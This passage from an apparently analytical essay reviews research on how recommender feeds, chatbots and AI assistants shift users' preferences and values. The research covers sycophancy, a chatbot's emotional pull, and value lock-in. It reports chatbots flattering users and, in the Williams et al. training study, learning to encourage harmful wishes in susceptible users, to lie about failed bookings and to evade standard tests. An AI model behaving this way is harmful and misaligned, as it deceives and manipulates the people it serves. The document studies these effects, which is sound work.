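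In a more useful test, the researchers trained feeds only against the neural network's estimate of how users behave, not on the simulated users themselves. The penalised feed still scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences, while an unpenalised feed scored 3.36. The network's estimate for the unpenalised feed was 7.17, more than twice its true score. The estimates ranked the feeds correctly, but an auditor who relied on them would have underestimated the damage.

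### Which changes count as safe

Carroll and colleagues list some changes that they more or less trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat a feed as suspect when it moves people far from these. This way, they don't have to define a harmful change.

One proposal is to treat any change from the user's starting preferences as unsafe. This assumes that those preferences deserve protection, even though an earlier feed may have helped to form them. It would also class a gardener's new love of astronomy as unsafe if she discovered it through her feed. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude and do not want a feed that keeps people's preferences fixed.

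Carroll and colleagues' other candidate is the way a person would change if her recommendations were random. Ideally, they would like to know how she would develop if she could see and take in everything on offer. Random posts at least stop the algorithm from choosing what she sees. But a random selection from a site full of scandals will consist mostly of scandals. In the simulation, users with random recommendations drifted in the opposite direction from the one in which the engagement feeds pushed them. The preferences that the researchers call "natural" are therefore the ones that a particular stock of posts tends to produce.

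They accept that any such list will be incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless feeds. That may be acceptable if engagement feeds do a lot of damage. But we can't learn from the simulation whether they do, because the researchers chose a set-up in which a planning feed would act on its incentive. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

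### Experiments on real feeds

Several research teams have since published experiments in which they randomly assigned real people to altered feeds. All took place in the United States and measured political attitudes, often including affective polarization, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). The detailed figures come from their 2024 preprint, *Social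 Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to use either the platform's own algorithm or a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

| Study | People and duration | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
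|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, three months | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of content instead of 53.7% | None found on eight measures; effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 X users, seven days | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party, out of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 X users, seven days | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder |
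| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 X users who began on the chronological feed, about seven weeks | Algorithm on for about half | Opinions on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no effect on partisanship or polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 X users who began on the algorithm, about seven weeks | Algorithm off for about half | None found |

The participant counts include the comparison groups, whose feeds didn't change. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group past about 5 percent of the others. On one question, about 25 percent of the people who switched X's algorithm on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who kept the chronological feed.

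The Facebook result is strong evidence against the simple echo-chamber theory that people soon become more moderate when they see less from their own side. The researchers studied a large sample over a long period, and Meta could not block publication. However, political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the typical user saw, so most of the posts the researchers moved down were not about politics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes another Meta experiment, in which researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers again detected no change in political attitudes.

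Piccardi and colleagues targeted a narrower kind of post. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as support for undemocratic practices or for partisan violence, and a browser extension moved posts with at least four of them up the feed for one group and down for another. The two groups' feelings towards the other party shifted by similar amounts in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the usual change in these feelings among Americans. Most participants did not notice the change to their feeds, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

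### Why switching off may not undo switching on

On X, switching the algorithm on changed users' opinions, but switching it off did not reverse the change. Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation that would also fit the earlier Meta results. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Users who later switch the algorithm off will still see posts from the accounts they found through it.

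The researchers had some direct evidence for this. They looked at what the chronological feed would now show users who had started on it. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not.

But the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from everyone else. They were somewhat older and better educated, and they had taken the trouble to change a default. Adjusting for measured differences did not alter the result, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that the two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control. If so, the algorithm might have influenced one kind of person and never affected the other.

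Experiments in which people leave a platform could help to separate these explanations, since leaving also cuts off the accounts they follow, but the results are mixed. Quitting Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment, but *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) found effects on polarization close to zero.

### Did the feeds gain from changing people?

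The X experiment shows that a feed in commercial use changed some people's opinions. It gives a lower limit on what Hardt and colleagues call the platform's performative power.

The study does not establish why the algorithm had this effect. Engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched to the algorithm, but the posts it showed may have been more engaging from the start. The feed would be acting on an incentive to change users only if the change of opinion itself increased engagement and training favoured certain posts for that reason. The algorithm may instead promote conservative activists because their posts get clicks immediately, or because of choices the company made. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

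The reranking study gives some reason to doubt that hostility, at least, increases engagement. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts did not significantly change how long they spent on X or how often they reposted. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. But the differences were mostly in the direction expected if hostility does increase engagement, and Piccardi and colleagues think a larger study might detect a small effect. Seven days may also be too short to see one. In the gardening example, the scandal version does not pull ahead until the fourth week.

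A company could test the claim by training one version of its feed on engagement over the next day and another on engagement over the next three months, then checking whether the second changes its users more and gains engagement by doing so. None of these experiments made that comparison. They show that a deployed feed can influence users, but the evidence that a feed gains by changing them still comes from simulations.

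### Opinions, values and time

The experiments provide even less evidence about lasting values. An opinion about a criminal investigation can change just because a person has heard new claims, true or false. Partisanship is closer to a lasting commitment, and it did not change. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from Hodler's university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts. The German evidence is consistent with this, since East Germans had lived under communism for decades.

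The researchers also did not check whether the changes lasted. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people while their feeds were still altered, Gauthier and colleagues at the end of the seven weeks, and Piccardi and colleagues the day after their experiment ended. Some effects had already faded by then. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not when they looked back on the week in the final survey.

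The accounts that people follow may last longer than any mood. A user who follows twenty activists on an algorithm's recommendation has changed her own surroundings, and those accounts will keep influencing her whether or not the algorithm does. In the rice-farming case, too, the community seemed to preserve a way of thinking among people who no longer grew rice.

This makes it hard to choose a baseline for a penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues tested. When the X experiment began, 76 percent of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. If X had recorded their preferences that day and penalised the feed for changing those preferences, the penalty would have protected any opinions the algorithm had already given them.

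## Chatbots and the wants of the people who use them

Unlike a recommender feed, a chatbot writes a new reply to every message, and its users often tell it what worries them, so it has more ways to influence them. It may even influence how much they want to use it. Companies want users to come back, and developers are increasingly interested in training chatbots on users' ratings. If talking to a chatbot makes people want to talk to it more, return visits and ratings can both rise without the chatbot becoming more helpful.

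### Five minutes with a stranger or a machine

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied this in two experiments. American adults recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their preference, to five minutes of text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. It had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person.

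The AI clearly did better than a human only with people who had chosen it. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied, but they did not find it significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's messages to both groups as equally empathetic, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

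Everyone then chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had something to share. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70.1 percent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. The difference also appeared among people who had initially wanted a human, so talking to the AI made people more likely to choose it even where its help was not clearly better.

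Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to choose the partner they had last. But their group sizes also show how many people in each group had chosen the AI before the conversation, and the change from those earlier choices is lopsided.

| Partner in the conversation | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

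The AI's share rose by only 2.4 points among people who talked to the AI, and fell by 16.7 points among people who talked to a stranger. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who found that talking to a stranger was better than they had feared. They rated strangers as much less judgemental afterwards. Since every participant talked to either the AI or a stranger, we can't tell how the answers would have changed without a conversation. The experiments show that AI and human conversations lead to different preferences, but they are weak evidence that five minutes with an AI makes people want AI more.

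### A month of daily conversations

The study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI is better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick one or more of four options, which were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference.

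| Topic of the daily chats | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The non-personal group used the same chatbot for the same month and hardly changed, so familiarity with the technology can't explain the result. After adjusting for the groups' different starting points, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Across all participants, though, the change was small (0.12 standard deviations).

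Participants could tick both "chatbot" and a human, so someone who ticked only humans on the first day and both on the last counts as having moved towards AI, though they may still prefer a human. The fall in the share choosing a human is therefore more worrying than any rise in the share choosing AI. That fall was significant only for the personal group, and even there, far more people still chose a human than chose AI.

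The study also lost many of its participants, with 981 remaining of the 2,539 who enrolled. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to quit, the final sample would favor AI more than the original one. And because the last survey came at the end of the 28 days of use, it can't show whether the preference would last after that use stopped.

People's preferences changed here, and the laboratory results suggest that their beliefs may have changed too. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Someone can come to believe that a chatbot comforts people well, and choose it more often for that reason, while caring about friendship as much as before. Neither study measured values such as how much people care about friendship.

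### Why wanting more of it proves little

People who try something and want it again have usually learnt something about it. Many of those who first chose a human in the experiments seem to have underestimated the AI. After talking to it, they rated its support as highly as people who chose the AI from the start had expected to rate it. If those ratings are accurate, their new preference is a better guide to what helps them than their old one.

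But people can also come to prefer one thing over another because the other has got worse. Suppose a man rates an evening's talk with his friends 7 out of 10 and a talk with a chatbot 6, so he talks to his friends. If the chatbot improves to 8, he switches to it and gains a point. If instead he starts to find his friends tiresome and their rating drops to 5, he also switches, but he loses a point. In both cases the company sees the same extra user, and he would truthfully say that he prefers the chatbot.

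Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found signs of the second case. Sycophantic chatbots flatter their users or agree with them too readily. The longest of the five experiments lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the US population. Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. Both their preferences and their experience of other people's company changed, but the results don't show whether they valued their friends any less.

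Like the planner who kept adding parking, a company would have to look beyond its own figures to know whether its chatbot served people well. For example, it could look at how satisfied users are with the rest of their social lives.

It would also help to know which chatbot behaviors cause the change. In the month-long study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to choose AI at the end and less likely to choose a human. These are only correlations, and people who already liked confiding in the chatbot may have drawn such replies from it. An experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) avoids this problem because the researchers set how strongly each chatbot sought a relationship with its user, then tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions.

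### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common flattery is by giving 11 leading models several thousand requests for personal advice. Some came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these posters that they were not at fault 51 percent of the time.

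Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their own lives, over eight rounds of messages. Half of them used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Compared with the other group, they rated themselves about one point (25 percent) more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain these results.

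Both groups talked to a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot persuading people that they had behaved badly. No forum had judged these quarrels, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiment therefore shows that the two chatbots led people to different judgements, but not which judgements were more accurate. A companion experiment with written scenarios, where most people agreed about who was at fault, found larger effects in the same direction.

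A judgement about one quarrel is a belief, and the willingness to apologise is a preference about what to do next. Someone can change both in ten minutes and still think that people who behave badly should apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured the effects straight after the conversation, so the changes may have been short-lived. The results seem repeatable, since the version they published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people and similar conclusions.

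Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people, given a choice of response styles, preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would reward flattery.

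### Training on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if a developer did this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle.

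Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learnt to do harmful things that pleased users. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence. When its booking tool failed, it told people their flights were booked.

Not all real users would reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only a small share of the simulated therapy users susceptible. The rest rated good advice highly. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learnt to recognise them from hints about their character and to encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

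If 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and the other 2 only of encouragement, a chatbot earns 98 thumbs up by giving everyone honest advice and 2 by encouraging everyone. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100 by giving each the response it approves of. Shrinking the susceptible group reduces the gain from treating its members differently but does not eliminate it.

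Standard tests may miss this behaviour. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored the same on published tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training, presumably because those tests contain few of the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

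The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and more often tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles the car park lessons, because a user who no longer wants the flight has no reason to complain that there isn't one.

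These early results show what training can produce, but they don't show what any company's chatbot does. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they instructed some simulated users to reward harm. They found similar behaviour in other models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot mostly exploited wants that users already had. It changed what users wanted in some of the booking conversations and in another set, where undecided users asked whether to try something harmful. These changes were also simulated, and they lasted only as long as the conversation.

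### Handing over moral judgements

Later work has looked at real conversations and ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They based their definition of values on Schwartz's.

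A transcript doesn't usually reveal a person's values, so the researchers could not check directly whether Claude had changed them. They measured the potential for distortion instead. For value judgements, this means that the user hands moral judgements, or her understanding of her own values, over to the AI, so that its values might override hers. Another Claude model graded each conversation:

| Level | What the user does | How often |
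|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values but decides for herself | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether she is a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI, for instance by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |

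The frequencies come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. They are rough, because the researchers validated the grading by checking that it was usually within one level of a human's, on a four-level scale that includes "none". Serious cases clustered in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8 percent of these conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds. Users in them asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude called partners toxic or manipulative and told users to leave, and the users seldom disagreed.

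At a rate of one in 2,100, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would still have about 48,000 severe cases daily. But none of these figures measures how often people's values change. Someone who asks a priest or a friend whether she behaved badly also defers to their judgement, and may come away understanding better what she already cared about. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. They also searched the transcripts for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted taking the AI's advice. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent, but none for value judgements.

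That may reflect the method more than the users. The researchers saw each conversation separately, and a person whose values had shifted over several months would have no reason to express regret in any one conversation. The study offers no evidence that Claude changed anyone's values, but it could easily have missed such a change.

The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really theirs. These low ratings are unsurprising, and less useful as a warning signal than they seem, because the researchers had often identified such cases by the users' regret.

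Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs up than average. They did not know that anything had gone wrong, and someone who had sincerely adopted new values probably would not know either.

So real ratings are higher for some of the conversations that a developer should worry about, as Williams and colleagues had assumed. Whether training makes those conversations more common depends on how a company uses the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a model that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies. When they picked the reply it scored highest out of up to 32, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. That preference model would neither have caused nor prevented the behaviour that Williams and colleagues saw.

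### Opinions that arrive with the wording

A chatbot can also affect people's opinions while they are busy with something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey right afterwards. The change of opinion therefore lasted at least a few minutes.

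Writers may not notice the influence, or may not mind it. In an experiment from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI's version until they were happy with it. They preferred the AI's paragraph in 63 percent of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

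They may well be right, since a good editor can find words for a thought that the writer couldn't express. But a writer who had just absorbed the assistant's view would give the same answer. A researcher can't tell which happened by comparing the final text with the writer's current opinion, and would need a record of what the writer thought before seeing the suggestion.

Removing an assistant's deliberate bias wouldn't make it neutral. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant must choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. Recommender feeds have the same problem.

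### When the change is for the better

Most people would welcome some of the most durable effects of chatbots. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the chatbot responded to the particular evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Because the participants changed a belief for reasons they could examine and reject, this is not value drift in the sense used here, even if some of them went on to want different things as a result.

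The durability of the change in belief doesn't make it legitimate, since a chatbot might also implant a false belief that lasts for months. The change is easier to defend because the participants knew what the chatbot was arguing and its arguments were mostly true. A satisfied user's rating would record neither fact.

The case for emotional support is more mixed. People who chose the AI found it more supportive than a stranger, and before the conversation they had expected to feel much less judged by it. Someone who has nobody to call at three in the morning may be right to want a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating every change in habits as a loss. People who rely on satellite navigation still get where they want to go, even though they can no longer steer by the stars. But Shi and colleagues argue that confiding in friends is also how people build and keep friendships.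 If so, someone who stops doing it may have fewer friends to turn to later.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users who confide in it to contact other people as well. This would also be an attempt to influence their preferences, back towards what they were on the first day. A user who had come to prefer the chatbot might find the reminders annoying and give them a thumbs down, and the company would have to decide whether to keep sending them.

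## Personal assistants that hold people to their old values

An AI system can change people's values, but it can also prevent them from changing. Suppose a woman of thirty tells her personal assistant that her career comes first. For years it accepts work trips for her, declines family invitations and picks out news about her industry. Then her father falls ill. Without the assistant, she might come to care more about family, but it keeps reminding her of the goals she set and arranging her days to suit them. She may still change, but more slowly.

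The static goals in Bob's case could similarly lock in one person's first values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all at Google DeepMind, ask what happens if everyone has such an assistant while the conditions of life keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* describes how a person's preferences change as she uses a system, and they extend this idea from one user to a population.

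### A user, an assistant and a moving environment

The model represents a user's values, *V*, as a list of 60 numbers. The assistant has its own estimate of them, *M*. A third list, *E*, stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Forty of the numbers concern society as a whole and twenty concern her own community. In simplified form, the lists change like this at each step:

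$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)\qquad E_{t+1}=E_t+v$$

The user moves a share α of the way towards the assistant's estimate of her. She also learns from experience, which moves her a share *w* of the way towards the values that suit her environment. The assistant corrects a share λ of its error about her. The environment moves by *v* and sometimes jumps suddenly. In the full simulation of 1,000 users, each user also moves towards the people she knows and changes slightly at random. Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence makes no difference to the average user if everyone faces the same environment, so we can leave it out for now.

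They call α "alignment strength" and acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her, not how well it understands or serves her. Because that picture comes from her past, when she is changing the assistant always pulls her towards who she used to be.

### How far behind the user falls

If the environment keeps moving in one direction at a constant speed *v*, the user and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, each a constant distance behind it. At every step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between itself and the user. It must move *v* per step to keep up, so the gap is *v*/λ.

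The user must also move by *v* at every step. Experience moves her forward by *w* times her lag behind the environment, while the assistant pulls her back by α times the gap. Setting the difference equal to *v* gives

$$w\cdot\text{lag}-\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lambda}=v\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{lag}=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The assistant's pull and learning rate both default to 0.1, the user's learning rate to 0.05, and the drift to 0.002 per step. The table also shows results with no pull and with a pull of 0.5.

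| Assistant's pull (α) | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The default pull doubles the user's lag, and a pull of 0.5 makes it six times as long. But the gap between user and assistant is 0.02 in every row, because it depends only on the drift and on how fast the assistant learns. A company that checked how well its assistants understood their users, or asked users whether their assistant knew what mattered to them, would get the same good result in all three cases. It could find the lag only by comparing its users with similar people who had no assistant.

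Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people use an assistant less when its picture of them is wrong. Under their formula, when the gap between the picture and the user is 0.02, the user relies on the assistant 99.8 percent of the time, however far user and assistant have both fallen behind the environment. They call this a "trust trap".

They prove that the total error, which combines the user's lag with the assistant's, rises whenever the pull increases. The damage can still be small. On the model's scale, where perfectly suited values score 1, the user's own values score 0.997 with no pull, 0.987 with the default pull and 0.891 with a pull of 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the environment never turns back. Under the model's standard drift, a random walk that often turns back, users would fall less far behind.

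### When conditions change suddenly

In one set of simulations, Tomašev and colleagues tested the assistant's pull more severely with a sudden change. They moved the best values by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until users regained 90 percent of their earlier score. Users recovered more slowly when the pull was stronger, and most slowly when it was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1, because the assistant then pulled them hard towards a badly outdated picture of their values.

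In another simulation, a jump of 1.5 hit two populations 30 steps into a run of 150. Users with a pull of 0.1 soon recovered, but those with a pull of 0.5 were still far behind at the end. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but they prove in their appendix that the effects of any single shock fade in this model. Using the model's equations and default rates, we calculate that a user closes half the distance in about 14 steps without an assistant's pull, about 25 with a pull of 0.1, and about 80 with a pull of 0.5. In the remaining 120 steps, the strongly pulled users could cover a little under two-thirds of the distance. They are locked in only in the sense that their values change too slowly to respond to new conditions, though this could last indefinitely if new shocks kept arriving before they had recovered.

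A strong pull also removes the warning signs. After the jump, a weakly pulled user moves away from her assistant's picture of her, and the equations imply that her reliance on the assistant falls to about 70 percent before it catches up. A strongly pulled user barely moves, so the assistant still seems to understand her, and her reliance never drops below about 94 percent.

Flattery can hide the mismatch even when the pull is weak. Tomašev and colleagues represent it with a number *s* from 0 to almost 1, which shrinks the mismatch that the user perceives:

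$$P(\text{use})=\exp\!\left(-5\,(1-s)\,\lVert V-M\rVert^2\right)$$

With *s* at 0.9, the weakly pulled user's reliance falls only to about 97 percent instead of 70. In the model, her reliance matters because the assistant carries out the tasks she delegates according to its old picture of her. Her reliance doesn't affect how her values develop, because Tomašev and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that the pull stays the same however much she uses the assistant. Even a user who had stopped using it would still feel the full pull, which is hard to believe.

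### Assistants that learn faster

The lag depends on the pull divided by the assistant's learning rate, so an assistant that updates its picture of the user quickly can have a lot of influence without holding her back much. With a pull of 0.5, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues caution that very rapid updating could make the assistant's picture swing back and forth. The kidney study gives another reason for caution, since a fast learner would also pick up every careless answer.

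The paper also proposes an assistant that varies how strongly it pulls the user toward its picture of her values. The pull weakens as her values get further from those that suit the environment, and returns to normal once she has caught up. In a simulation that began with a pull of 0.8, this freed a user whom an ordinary assistant would have held back. But when only the pull changed, the assistant's picture stayed near her old values, so it drew her back as the pull returned. The remedy worked better when the assistant also learned her values faster while she was behind.

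### Do real assistants pull people back?

The model assumes that assistants have outdated pictures of their users and that these pictures influence the users. There is some evidence for the first assumption. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants that serve the same user over a long period, the user stopped wanting spicy food and pork. A memory system that kept an edited summary crossed them out, while one that looked up old records did worse at keeping track. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also found that language models have difficulty with changing preferences.

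Assistants may act on a remembered preference even where it doesn't apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as thrift or impatience in the memories of eight models, then gave the models professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. With these memories, the models chose worse settings for their software tools 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories.

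Memory can also make an assistant more flattering. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and used them to build memory profiles. When models had these profiles while giving personal advice, excessive agreement rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more flattery in memory systems than in models that read the earlier chats directly.

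None of this shows that such an assistant keeps users' values closer to their old ones. The best evidence of something similar comes from an extreme group, people who showed delusional thinking, whose chat logs Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The users tended to cause sharp, immediate increases in delusion, while the chatbots kept it going over long stretches, mainly because their earlier replies influenced their later ones. A chatbot could preserve a user's old values in the same way, by building on what it has already said, but these logs concern false beliefs rather than values.

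Other experiments found that AI systems moved people away from their first position. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions on topics such as investing, sharing money and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with having no chatbot. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3 percent of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

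This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. They became more accurate on questions with a right answer and more confident in their choices on the others. But a first leaning on an unfamiliar task is much easier to give up than a value held for years. Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test, and conversations with a chatbot weakened those too. In an experiment from *Just the Facts* (2026), even a single tailored message from an AI, with no conversation, greatly reduced these beliefs.

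In these cases the AI brought in outside information, whereas the assistant in the DeepMind model pulls users only towards a record of themselves. The size and even the direction of the real pull probably depend on how much an assistant draws on each. The lag grows if the assistant also chooses what its user sees of the world. Tomašev and colleagues model this by replacing part of the environment the user learns from with the assistant's picture of her. With the default settings and half of the environment replaced, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

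### Lock-in across a population

People also change their surroundings. If most voters still want what they wanted twenty years ago, governments will change more slowly too. In one extension of the model, the environment moves partly towards the population's average values. If it does so at the same rate as people learn, 0.05 per step, the environment changes more slowly than it would under outside forces alone: at half the speed when assistants have no pull, a third with the default pull, and a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

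Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", and it makes lock-in even harder to notice. With a pull of 0.5, users now lag by only about 0.03 instead of 0.24, because their institutions have slowed down with them. Users agree with their assistants and are well suited to their institutions, though both have nearly stopped changing.

Values can also become more uniform. Tomašev and colleagues find that strong social influence draws communities with different needs towards the same average. In a stable environment, personal assistants do not contribute to this, because an assistant stops influencing its user's values once its picture of them is accurate. A company's principles have a lasting effect because they do not adapt to the user. Suppose the assistant's picture of each user moves towards fixed company values as quickly as it moves towards the user's own. With the default settings,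 two communities whose best values are +1 and −1 would end up at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never had contact.

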